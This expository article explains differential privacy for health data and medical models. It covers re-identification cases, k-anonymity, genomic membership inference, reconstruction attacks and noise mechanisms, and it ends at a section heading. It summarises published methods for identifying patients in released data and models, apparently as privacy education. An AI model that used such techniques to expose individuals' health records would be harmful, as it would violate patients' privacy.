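# Differential privacy for health data and medical models: what it guarantees and what it costs

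## How health data are released and how patients are identified in them

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes from a dataset. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Hospitals, health ministries and researchers now consider it when releasing something built on patient records, but they hesitate because it adds random noise, which makes the results less accurate. The argument for accepting less accurate results is largely that patients can be identified in data released by older methods, which removed names or published only totals.

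### What the holders of patient data publish

Some data holders release record-level data, a table with one row per patient or hospital visit. Researchers value these tables because they can use them to answer questions the holder didn't anticipate. In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, collected nearly a hundred fields per medical encounter on about 135,000 employees and relatives. It gave a copy of the data to researchers and sold another to industry (Sweeney, 2002, *k-Anonymity*).

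Other holders publish only statistics, such as counts, rates and averages. In genetics these are often tables of how common each DNA variant is among the people studied. According to NHGRI, the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), researchers use such tables to check the results of other studies and interpret genetic tests.

A data holder can also release a trained model, such as one that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, without releasing the X-rays. Developers want to train such models on data from patients at many hospitals. However, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) note in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* that even algorithms approved for diagnosis are often based on fewer than 1,000 cases from a single centre.

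Contracts and vetting can limit who receives the data, but they work only if recipients follow the rules. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese online marketplace offered data from UK Biobank, a research collection covering 500,000 British volunteers. The records were de-identified, but Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, is concerned that they left approved research after access had been granted. UK Biobank is now reopening in phases with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). Once a copy has leaked, the volunteers are protected only by whatever UK Biobank did to the data before sharing it.

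### Removing names

Data holders usually de-identify records by deleting or coarsening names, addresses, telephone numbers and other details that point to a person. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, distinguished de-identified data from anonymous data, which nobody can link back to a person by any means. In one of her examples, about five Black women lived year-round in Provincetown, Massachusetts, so a nameless record of a Black woman with that town's postcode could belong to only about five people. Medical images can also identify patients because, as Ziller and colleagues note, software can render a three-dimensional head scan as a recognisable face.

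Most of the risk of identification comes from ordinary details, because they can single people out in combination. In the 1997 voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had 54,805 names, Sweeney found that birth date alone was unique for 12% of voters, birth date and sex for 29%, and birth date and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode) for 69%. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains that two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of 365 birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, far more than the number of voters. For the whole United States, she estimated that the combination of sex, birth date and ZIP code was probably unique for 87% of people. Philippe Golle later calculated the share to be about 63%.

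Re-identification means linking a supposedly anonymous record to a named person. Sweeney's best-known demonstration of it concerned William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a college ceremony on 18 May 1996 and spent a night in hospital. The Group Insurance Commission's data included his record, without his name but with his birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney, then a graduate student, linked the record to him using the Cambridge voter list, which she bought for twenty dollars. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

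*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) challenges this account of Weld's re-identification. It showed that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so the matched record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code, who would not have appeared on the list. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, and from this Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that no other man there shared Weld's birthday. That estimate is somewhat too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. Barth-Jones argues that news reports made the match secure, because they had published the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza, and anyone could look for a record that fitted these details.

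Barth-Jones took this to mean that Weld was an unusual target, and he argued that US federal rules have since greatly reduced the risk. But it also means that a newspaper can be used instead of a voter list to identify a patient. Sweeney later tested this in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, using newspaper stories about hospital visits to identify patients in hospital data from Washington State. She found the matching record 43% of the time.

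### Hiding each patient in a group

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder first lists the quasi-identifiers, which are the columns that an outsider might find elsewhere, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code. The holder then coarsens or deletes values until every combination of quasi-identifier values in the table appears in at least k rows. Anyone who uses those columns to link a person to the table then finds at least k candidate rows.

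The table below, adapted from *ℓ-Diversity* by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, shows eight of twelve patients at an invented hospital, with k equal to 4. The hospital publishes only the last three columns.

| Patient | True ZIP code | True age | Nationality | Published ZIP code | Published age | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13053 | 28 | Russian | 130xx | under 30 | Heart disease |
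| 2 | 13068 | 29 | American | 130xx | under 30 | Heart disease |
| 3 | 13068 | 21 | Japanese | 130xx | under 30 | Viral infection |
| 4 | 13053 | 23 | American | 130xx | under 30 | Viral infection |
| 9 | 13053 | 31 | American | 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 10 | 13053 | 37 | Indian | 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 11 | 13068 | 36 | Japanese | 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 12 | 13068 | 35 | American | 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |

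Suppose a woman sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. She cannot tell which of the last four rows is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns that he does too. She has inferred a sensitive attribute without re-identifying his record. This can also happen in large datasets. Machanavajjhala and colleagues considered 60,000 records with k equal to 5 and three equally common conditions, unrelated to the other columns. They calculated that in about one group in 81, everyone would have the same condition by chance, which would expose about 740 people.

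A group can also reveal a patient's condition when its rows list different conditions. The same woman has a 21-year-old Japanese friend in the hospital, so she knows that her friend's row is among the first four, which list either heart disease or a viral infection. If she also knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, she can be nearly sure that her friend has a viral infection.

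Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, which protects Bob's group by requiring each group to contain a good spread of conditions. Patients can also be exposed when a table is combined with outside information, as Sweeney had already shown. She built two k-anonymous versions of the same records, one with blurred ZIP codes and the other with blurred birth years. Joining them on the diagnosis column restored both details and made two patients unique again. A data holder can prevent this by basing each new release on the last one, but this doesn't work for tables that others publish or for what the neighbours saw. The protection k-anonymity gives depends on the holder guessing correctly which facts outsiders have.

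### Publishing only totals

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a given person's DNA was part of a pool. The same method works on a table of averages, which geneticists had until then considered safer to publish than individual records.

The method uses positions in the genome where people commonly carry one of two variants. At each position *j* a person's own frequency of the first variant, *Y*, is 0, 0.5 or 1. The attacker compares it with the frequency in the study, *M*, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, *Pop*:

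D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

A positive value means that the person is closer to the study than to the general population. Take a variant with a frequency of 0.5 in the population, and a study of 100 people that includes someone whose own frequency is 1. That one participant should pull the study's average up to about 0.505, so D is 0.500 − 0.495, or 0.005. At a single position this is worthless, since chance differences among the other 99 people shift the average much further. But those differences go in both directions and largely cancel over many positions, while the participant's own small pulls accumulate. The attacker averages D over all *s* positions and divides by its standard error:

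T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

For someone outside the study T should lie near zero. For a participant it grows with the number of positions.

In simulations based on 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect a person who supplied between a tenth and a thousandth of the DNA. They also mixed real DNA in the laboratory and identified every contributor to each pool of more than 40 people, with no false positives. The attacker must already have the target's genotype and data from a well-matched reference population. A parent's or child's genotype can sometimes be used instead of the target's.

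Membership inference means working out whether a known person's record is in the data. Everyone in a registry of HIV patients has HIV, so an attacker who learns only that someone is listed also learns their diagnosis. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give the records of an abortion clinic as another example in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*. A genetic study of a disease raises the same problem when it reports the frequencies of variants separately for patients who have the disease.

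In response to the finding, NIH moved its summary results from open to controlled access, according to NHGRI's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*. Ten years later, it restored open access for most studies. Green (2018) announced the change in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* and stressed how useful pooled results are for finding variants that contribute to disease. The mathematics of the attack had not changed since 2008, but NIH now balanced the risk against the usefulness of the data differently.

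Published totals can reveal more than whether someone is in the dataset. Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its 80 patients carry the sickle-cell gene, and elsewhere that 11 of the 79 who live outside a certain village do. Then the one patient from the village must be a carrier. Each published count gives an equation about the hidden values, and with enough equations an attacker can solve for nearly every patient's values. Recovering the content of the original records from what the data holder has published is called reconstruction.

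Rounding or blurring the counts protects patients less than one would hope. Dwork and colleagues describe a 2003 theorem by Dinur and Nissim, which shows that if a data holder answers every possible counting question about a group of patients, and each answer is off by less than a fortieth of the group's size, an attacker can correctly recover a yes-or-no attribute for at least nine patients in ten. Nobody publishes every possible count, but later attacks need only about as many counts as there are patients, provided the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of patients, which is 100 for 10,000 patients. Dwork and Roth, in a textbook quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, state as a general law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

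### Publishing a trained model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train one on chest X-rays, a developer feeds in images that doctors have already labelled as pneumonia or healthy, compares the formula's output with each label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the numbers depend on every image used. A model can fit peculiarities of individual training images as well as the general appearance of pneumonia, especially when the model is large and there are few patients. It then tends to be more confident about those patients than about new ones, and an attacker can use that difference to test whether a patient's image was in the training data. *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* lists poor generalisation, memorisation and the way models are built among the causes of leakage.

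Data can also leak during training. In federated learning, hospitals keep their images and exchange only updates to a shared model. Ziller and colleagues cite work in which researchers rebuilt images from this process in enough detail to show a missing breast, a sign of earlier cancer. Researchers disagree about how often attacks succeed against realistic medical models.

Any protection for models has to be weighed against their usefulness, which medical studies commonly measure by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Ziller and colleagues' model for pneumonia in children reached 96.0% when they trained it without privacy protection. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model with a high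 value can still miss many patients if a hospital sets the alarm threshold too high.

### The demand for a guarantee

Each of these failures depended on information the data holder had not considered: a news story, a second table or a relative's genotype. One response is to require protection against all outside knowledge. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) attributes this goal to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that access to a database should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork later proved that no useful release can meet this standard.

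Suppose a woman who smokes takes part in a study that finds smoking causes cancer, the kind of finding medical research is meant to produce. An insurer who knows she smokes then concludes that she has a higher risk of cancer. The insurer would have learned the same thing if she had not taken part, so Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a breach of her privacy.

Data holders can meet a narrower requirement, which is that an attacker should learn nearly the same things about a patient whether or not that patient's record is in the data. This must hold even if the attacker knows every other record in full, because data holders cannot find out what attackers know now or will know in ten years. Dwork and colleagues designed differential privacy to meet this requirement.

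## What differential privacy guarantees and how noise provides it

Suppose a county health department wants to publish how many residents have a rare disease, and its records show 12. An attacker knows the diagnosis of every resident but one, and has counted 11 patients. If the department publishes the true number, the attacker learns that the last resident has the disease. If it adds a random number and publishes 13, the attacker can't be certain, because 13 could also have come from a true count of 11. Differential privacy limits how much more likely any published number can be when the true count is 12 than when it is 11.

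### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, compare datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. They call two such datasets neighbours. A randomised procedure is differentially private if every possible result is nearly as likely on one neighbour as on the other:

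Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- *D* and *D′* are neighbouring datasets, such as the county's records with and without one resident.
- *M* is the procedure, or mechanism, which takes in a dataset and returns whatever the data holder publishes.
- *S* is any set of possible results, for instance "a published count of 13 or more".
- *Pr* is a probability that comes only from the procedure's random choices. The patients' data count as fixed.
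- *ε* (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and *e* is the constant 2.718.
- *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance.

The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, in both directions, and for every *S*. The original 2006 definition, which computer scientists now call pure differential privacy, had no δ. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ to relax the rule for unlikely results.

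In pure differential privacy, ε alone sets the bound. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that data holders typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, but often raise it to 10 for deep learning.

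A procedure that always gives the same answer for the same data cannot meet the definition unless it ignores the data. If the county always publishes the exact count, the result "12" is certain when the count is 12 and impossible on a neighbouring dataset where the count is 11, which no finite ε allows. Rounding to the nearest ten fails for the same reason, because at some counts one extra patient changes the rounded value.

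The definition limits the ratio of probabilities because limiting their difference would allow some procedures that expose patients' records. Dwork and colleagues consider one that publishes each person's full record with some small probability, such as one in a thousand. Any given patient's presence changes the probabilities by only 0.001, but a hospital with 10,000 patients would expose about ten full records per release on average. A limit on the ratio rules this procedure out, because a patient's record has zero probability of appearing in a release from data that don't contain it.

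A positive δ allows a little of this. A procedure that picks one of *n* patients at random and publishes that patient's full record can satisfy the inequality once δ reaches 1/n. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give δ ≤ 1/n as best practice. That upper limit is too high, and Dwork and colleagues ask for a δ much smaller than 1/n. For 10,000 patients, 1/n is 10⁻⁴. Many of the reviewed studies used values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, though others did not report δ.

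### What a patient can and cannot expect

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards institute NIST has since finalised, explains what differential privacy guarantees by imagining the same person in two worlds. In one she has a smartphone, a credit card and social media accounts, and in the other she lives in a remote cabin and nobody knows she exists. Any consequence of a differentially private release should be about as likely in both worlds.

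The guarantee covers consequences as well as published numbers. Suppose a woman's record is not in the county's data, and there is a 2% chance that an insurer will turn her down after reading the published figures. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding her record can raise that chance to 2.2% at most. With ε = 1, the limit is 5.4%. These limits hold whatever the insurer already knows and however much computing power it has.

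Others can still learn things about her. As in the earlier smoking example, an insurer can apply a study's general finding to her. Dwork and Roth point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2013) that a smoker might also benefit from the finding by deciding to quit. Such inferences can be very accurate even though they don't depend on the person's own record. If nearly every former worker at an asbestos plant has lung disease, a noisy count will show it, and anyone who knows that a man worked there can guess his diagnosis.

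### Measuring one person's influence

To hide one person's contribution, the data holder first has to work out how large it could be. The most that one person's data can change a result is the result's sensitivity. For a numerical result *f*, it is the largest possible gap between neighbours:

S(f) = max |f(D) − f(D′)|

A count of patients has a sensitivity of 1, because one person adds at most 1 to it. The total number of days patients spend in hospital has no such limit, because one patient could stay for years. The data holder can set a limit by counting at most 30 days per patient, which makes the sensitivity 30 but undercounts longer stays.

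When a release contains several numbers, the holder adds up the changes in all of them. A table that counts patients by age group still has a sensitivity of 1, because each patient falls into only one group. Dwork and colleagues showed that this holds for any number of groups, so each cell needs only as much noise as a single count. Earlier methods had added more noise as tables grew.

Sensitivity depends on the question, not on the records. The county can calculate it before looking at the records and can publish the amount of noise it uses without revealing anything about them.

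### Adding Laplace noise

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number *Y* to the true answer:

M(D) = f(D) + Y

The number comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

p(y) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|y|/b), with b = S(f) / ε

The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of √2 × b. A smaller ε or a larger sensitivity means more noise.

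For the county's count, *b* is 1 when ε = 1. If the true count is 12, the department publishes 13 only when the noise is 1, which has a density of 0.184. If the true count is 11, the noise must be 2, which has a density of 0.068. The first density is 2.7 times the second, which is the factor e¹ that the definition allows. Every published value above 12 gives this ratio, and every value below 11 gives its inverse, so an attacker learns no more from an implausible result such as 40 than from 13.

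The table below gives the size of the noise for three values of ε and compares it with counts of 12 and 12,000.

| ε for the count | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of the noise | Standard deviation relative to 12 | Standard deviation relative to 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | ±3 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 14 | ±30 | 118% | 0.12% |
| 0.05 | 28 | ±60 | 236% | 0.24% |

At ε = 1, the department will usually publish a number between 9 and 15, which is accurate enough for planning a clinic. At ε = 0.1, the noise is so large that the department would report a negative number of patients about 15% of the time. A count of 12,000 receives the same amount of noise but hardly changes. Differential privacy therefore mostly makes small counts less accurate, and in health data these often describe rare diseases, small places and minorities.

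### Several releases from the same records

Health departments rarely publish just one number. Suppose this one publishes the same count twenty times, with fresh noise each time and ε = 1. Anyone can average the twenty figures, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to about 0.3, and then tell a true count of 12 from one of 11 fairly reliably.

The composition rule accounts for this. If a data holder makes several releases from the same records, with budgets ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then all of them together satisfy differential privacy with

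ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The budgets of separate results add because their probabilities multiply. If one result is up to e^ε₁ times as likely with a patient's record as without it, and an independent second result is up to e^ε₂ times as likely, the pair is up to e^(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely. The twenty repeated counts have a total ε of 20. Any δs also add.

Now suppose the department decides on a total budget of 1 for twenty different tables, each of which includes every patient. An equal split leaves ε = 0.05 per table, so each cell receives noise with a standard deviation of about 28. A count of 12 patients is then useless, and more than a quarter of such counts would come out negative. If the department instead used half the budget on its most important table, the noise there would have a standard deviation of 2.8, but on the other nineteen tables it would rise to 54. Someone has to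 decide in advance which questions matter most, and researchers who think of a new question later may find no budget left.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the rule still holds when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, provided the data holder stops answering once the privacy budget runs out. The rule also applies across institutions. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish statistics at ε, a patient who attended both has a guarantee of 2ε. By contrast, Sweeney's two k-anonymous tables lost their protection when she joined them. But a hospital can only control the ε of its own releases, so there may be nobody who has added up a patient's total across all the places that hold her data.

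### Gaussian noise and tighter accounting

Simple addition assumes the worst at every release. A data holder who makes many releases can usually prove a smaller total, at the price of accepting a δ above zero. The usual tool for this is the Gaussian mechanism, which draws its noise from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Mohammadi and colleagues give the standard deviation it needs as

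σ ≥ Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here Δ₂ is a different measure of sensitivity. The holder squares the change that one person makes to each number in a release, adds the squares and takes the square root, rather than adding up the changes themselves.

The bell curve needs a δ because its tails fall away ever more steeply. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ for the county's count is about 4.8. Most published values are less than 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 12 as if it is 11, which is within the permitted factor, but values above about 35 exceed it. If the true count is 12, the chance of publishing such a value is roughly one in a million, well below δ. The failure is also mild, because a value just above 35 exceeds the permitted ratio only slightly and does not reveal anyone's full record, as the procedure that publishes a random patient's record could.

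For a single count, Gaussian noise is larger than Laplace noise, with a standard deviation of 4.8 against 1.4, but the Gaussian mechanism does better as the number of releases grows. In the earlier example of twenty tables, suppose one patient changes one cell by 1 in each. Laplace noise scales with the sum of these changes, which is 20, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 4.5. At a total ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise on each cell then has a standard deviation of about 22, compared with 28 for Laplace noise. With a hundred tables, the figures would be 48 and 141.

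This gain depends on accounting for the tables together. If the department gave each of the twenty tables an ε of 0.05 and a share of δ, then added them up, it would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 109. Joint accounting reduces that to 22 with no loss of protection. The proof of the formula in *Our Data, Ourselves*, which uses a slightly different constant, assumes that ε is at most 1, so a developer who wants an ε of 8 or 10 should instead use software that calculates the noise properly.

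Training a model can involve thousands of noisy steps, each depending on the one before. For this, developers mostly use Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratios instead of the largest one. For a chosen number α above 1, it requires that

1/(α − 1) × ln E[(p(o) / p′(o))^α] ≤ ε

In this formula *o* is a result that the procedure produces from *D′*, p(o) and p′(o) are its probabilities (or densities) under *D* and *D′*, and E is the average over these results. A larger α gives more weight to rare results that are much more likely under one dataset than the other. The developer adds up the Rényi losses of all the steps and converts the total into an ordinary ε and δ.

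Mohammadi and colleagues put the total ε for *T* training steps at roughly √T times the ε of one step, whereas simple addition gives *T* times. Over 10,000 steps, the total is therefore about 100 times the ε of one step instead of 10,000 times. The approximation works when each step's ε is small. By chance, some steps then produce outputs that are more likely with the patient's data and others produce outputs that are more likely without it, and much of this difference cancels out.

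Near and Darais recommend Rényi differential privacy and two similar variants over working directly with ε and δ, because these variants do not allow the sudden exposure of a whole record. They consider the variants unnecessary when a data holder releases only a few statistics.

But conversion can make reported budgets misleading. Near and Darais describe a guarantee under one of these variants that converts to ε = 1.45 if the holder picks δ = 0.01 and to ε = 4.39 if the holder picks δ = 10⁻²⁰, even though the noise and the protection are identical. An ε reported without its δ is therefore hard to interpret, and two ε values are comparable only at the same δ.

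### What others can do with a release

Once the county has published a noisy count, no further processing can ever weaken the guarantee, whether someone rounds the number, combines it with a voter list or feeds it into a model. Dwork and colleagues call this closure under post-processing. It holds because any later calculation works the same way on a published 13 whether the true count was 12 patients or 11.

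Data holders benefit from this too. The department can round its figures to whole numbers and replace negative counts with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, although replacing negatives makes small counts too high on average. A hospital that has trained a model with differential privacy can let doctors run it as often as they like without using up more of the privacy budget. But Mohammadi and colleagues note that if the hospital keeps training the model on patients' records, each update uses up more of the budget.

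The rule covers only steps that don't go back to the original records. If an official at the health department compared each noisy figure with the true one and drew new noise whenever they differed by more than 5, the guarantee would no longer hold. A published figure of 17 could then have come from a count of 12 but not from a count of 11, so the attacker in this example would know for certain that the last resident has the disease.

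### Images, visits and patients

The definition protects one person, but software protects whatever unit the data holder specifies, often one row of a table. A patient may have many rows, such as one for each visit or X-ray. Under pure differential privacy, a procedure that protects one row at ε protects a group of *k* rows at kε, a property called group privacy. It holds because removing one row changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing *k* rows one at a time changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

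Suppose a hospital publishes visit statistics at ε = 1 per visit. The data of a patient who came once can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a patient who came ten times, the bound is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further, because removing each additional visit multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε and adds another δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per visit, ten visits give the patient a total δ of nearly 0.13. Protection is therefore weakest for patients with the most records, who are usually the sickest.

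Near and Darais argue that the choice of unit often matters more in practice than the choice of ε. In one of their examples, a dataset of taxi trips, protecting each trip hides whether someone took a particular ride, but not where that person regularly goes, such as home or work. The same problem arises with dialysis, which many patients attend three times a week. If each visit is protected separately, an attacker could not tell whether a woman came on a certain Tuesday, but might well find out that she is on dialysis.

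The hospital can fix this by limiting how much each patient contributes. If it keeps at most ten visits per patient, the sensitivity of a visit count is 10. It can then guarantee ε = 1 for the whole patient by adding noise with a standard deviation of 14 instead of 1.4. A lower limit requires less noise but discards more visits by the patients who come most often. Near and Darais warn against limits that reset every day or month, because these hide what someone did in one month but don't hide a pattern that repeats every month.

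Software can also define neighbours in different ways. Dwork and colleagues add or remove one person, while others replace one person with another, which keeps the dataset the same size. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove definition may be only 2ε under replacement. To show how well it protects its patients, a hospital that reports "ε = 1" also needs to state whether the unit is an image, a visit or a patient, and which definition of neighbour it uses.

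Group privacy also explains why noise harms small studies so much. Removing all 100 patients from a dataset and adding 100 others makes 200 changes. At ε = 0.0001, even those changes alter the probability of any result by at most about 2%. Any result would be almost equally likely whoever the patients were and whatever diseases they had, so the release would be useless. Dwork and colleagues conclude that useful statistics need an ε of at least about 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so the strongest workable guarantee is weaker for smaller datasets.

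### Who adds the noise

In all these examples, the county or hospital holds the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. This is called the central model. NIST notes that it needs the least noise, but patients have to trust the data holder. Differential privacy does not protect the raw records if somebody steals them.

In the local model, each person adds noise to their data before sending it to the collector. The oldest method of this kind is randomised response, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to ask embarrassing questions. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, about 73% of answers are true. Nobody else can be sure whether any one person's answer is true, but the collector knows the error rate and can correct the total for it.

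The local model is much less accurate than the central model. Suppose the rare disease has 12 patients among 10,000 residents, and the county asks everyone in this way. It should expect about 2,689 yes answers even if nobody is ill, and the 12 patients raise that by only five or six. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 96, compared with 1.4 in the central model at the same ε. In general, the local model's error grows with the square root of the number of people, while the central model's noise stays the same.

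Hiding all the values in a full medical record is harder still. Sung, Cha and Park (2021), in *Local Differential Privacy in the Medical Domain to Protect Sensitive Information*, tested this at Yonsei University in Seoul with an intensive-care database. After dropping patients with missing values, they had 4,740, of whom 1,143 had died. They added a form of Laplace noise to each patient's values, including heart rate, blood tests and whether the patient was on a ventilator. They adapted the noise to avoid impossible values, such as a negative breathing rate. They then trained several kinds of model on the noisy records to predict which patients would die in hospital.

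Sung and colleagues' best model, a random forest, was right for 80.1% of patients when they trained it on the original data. At ε = 0.1 its accuracy fell to 75.7%, no better than the 75.9% they would get by predicting that everyone survives. Accuracy rose again as they increased ε, and they suggested values between 1,000 and 10,000 for this dataset. The formal guarantee is meaningless at those values, since e¹⁰⁰⁰ has more than 400 digits. They also appear to have applied ε separately to each of more than twenty values, in which case the total ε for each patient is even larger because of composition.

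The study covers only one dataset, and accuracy is a blunt measure here because even the model without noise beat the trivial guess by just four percentage points. Still, the result fits the theory. The local model suits companies that collect a few simple facts from millions of phones. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes the model's main benefit as protecting people who don't trust the collector. But a hospital needs a patient's true blood results to treat her, so it already holds the data that the local model would hide. For the hospital's own statistics, the central model is far more accurate and requires little extra trust. Adding noise at the source makes more sense when hospitals send data to an outside party that they or their patients do not trust.

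## Releasing health statistics and synthetic patient records

A hospital or ministry that holds patient records can use differential privacy to publish either a chosen list of statistics, each with noise added, or a table of artificial patients built from noisy statistics. Researchers often prefer the table because they can open it in their usual software and ask questions that nobody planned for, but it is harder to tell which of its answers to trust.

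### Noisy answers to a fixed list of questions

Technology companies took the first route with several health-related datasets, most of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines gives the datasets' privacy budgets in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

| Release | What it measures | ε per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google Community Mobility Reports | Visits to workplaces and public places, time spent at home | 2.64 |
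| Facebook Movement Range Maps | How much people move, how many stay at home | 2 |
| Google Search Trends Symptoms | Searches for symptoms such as fever | 1.68 |
| Google Vaccination Search Insights | Searches about COVID-19 vaccination | 2.19 (δ = 10⁻⁵) |
| Apple Health Type Usage | Which types of health data people use in HealthKit | 2 (local model) |

In Google's mobility reports, each user counts towards at most six figures a day, each with an ε of 0.44. The privacy budget resets daily, so a user's total ε over 30 days is about 79, which formally guarantees almost no privacy for a month's routine. Google also used extra budget when it changed how it calculates the figures, but didn't state exactly how much. Facebook left out regions with fewer than 300 users, apparently by checking the exact count, so a single person could determine whether a region appeared.

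Apple and Google also collected statistics from their exposure-notification system, in which phones warned people who had been near an infected person. Each phone added noise to its own report at a local ε of 8. This noise hides very little, since 99.97% of answers would be true at that ε if the phones used simple randomised response. The protection comes mainly from combining many phones' reports before anyone reads them, which gives a smaller ε for the published totals. Ted points out that the paper describing the system omits the unit of protection, the number of totals and the minimum number of participants. Without these, outsiders cannot work out a user's guarantee.

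The main advantage of noisy statistics for an analyst is that the data holder can publish the exact distribution of the noise. In *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, De Fondeville (2026) treats the noise as another source of uncertainty in a statistical test, alongside the chance differences between samples that statisticians already allow for.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and the risk of infection is 5% at one and 8% at the other. With exact counts, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference about 78% of the time. If each hospital publishes its count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, a test that allows for the noise would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. If the risk were 5% at both hospitals, an analyst who ignored the noise would still find a "significant" difference about 35% of the time, instead of the intended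 5%.

### Census counts and death rates

Noise can distort health figures even when the health data are exact. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population. In the United States, the deaths come from death certificates, but the population figures are based on the census, and the Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 counts. Suppose 4 of the 50 Black men over 75 in a rural county die in one year, which is a rate of 8%. If noise changes the 50 to 35, the calculated rate rises to 11.4%. If noise changes it to 3, the calculated rate is an impossible 133%.

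Before the 2020 census results came out, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery calculated death rates from the Census Bureau's original 2010 counts and from a trial version with the new noise, in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States* (2020). The noise changed the rates more for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, and more in rural and thinly populated areas. The noise alone could therefore make a gap between groups appear to grow or shrink. In *Differential Privacy in the 2020 Census Will Distort COVID-19 Rates* (2021), Hauer and Santos-Lozada found that some COVID-19 death rates would exceed 100%. The distortion was largest in groups of fewer than 1,000 people, which made up 40% of all county groups defined by age and sex.

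The Bureau had released the trial data to get this kind of criticism, and it responded mainly by raising the privacy budget. The first trial version used an ε of 4 for the tables about people. *Formally Private Case Studies* gives the final value for the persons file as 17.14, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Both studies therefore overstate the noise in the final published counts. The Bureau also advised users to combine small areas, and pointed out that the original 2010 counts were not exact either, because it had swapped some households between places to protect their privacy.

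De Fondeville describes the Bureau's use of trial data as a "utility-first" strategy, in which the data holder starts from the accuracy that users need and then looks for the strongest protection compatible with it. The resulting formal guarantee is weak. It is weaker still for all the census files together, because the detailed counts by age, sex and race that death rates require came in a later file with its own privacy budget. Ted puts that budget at 4.96, compared with 2.63 for the first file, in the units of the variant the Bureau used, a relative of Rényi differential privacy.

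Some of the remaining error comes from adjustments the Bureau made after adding noise. These made the counts more useful, for example by removing negative populations, but that tends to make very small groups look too large. The Bureau has also published many of the noisy counts from before the adjustments. These look odd, but analysts know how their errors behave and can allow for them.

### Building records from noisy tables

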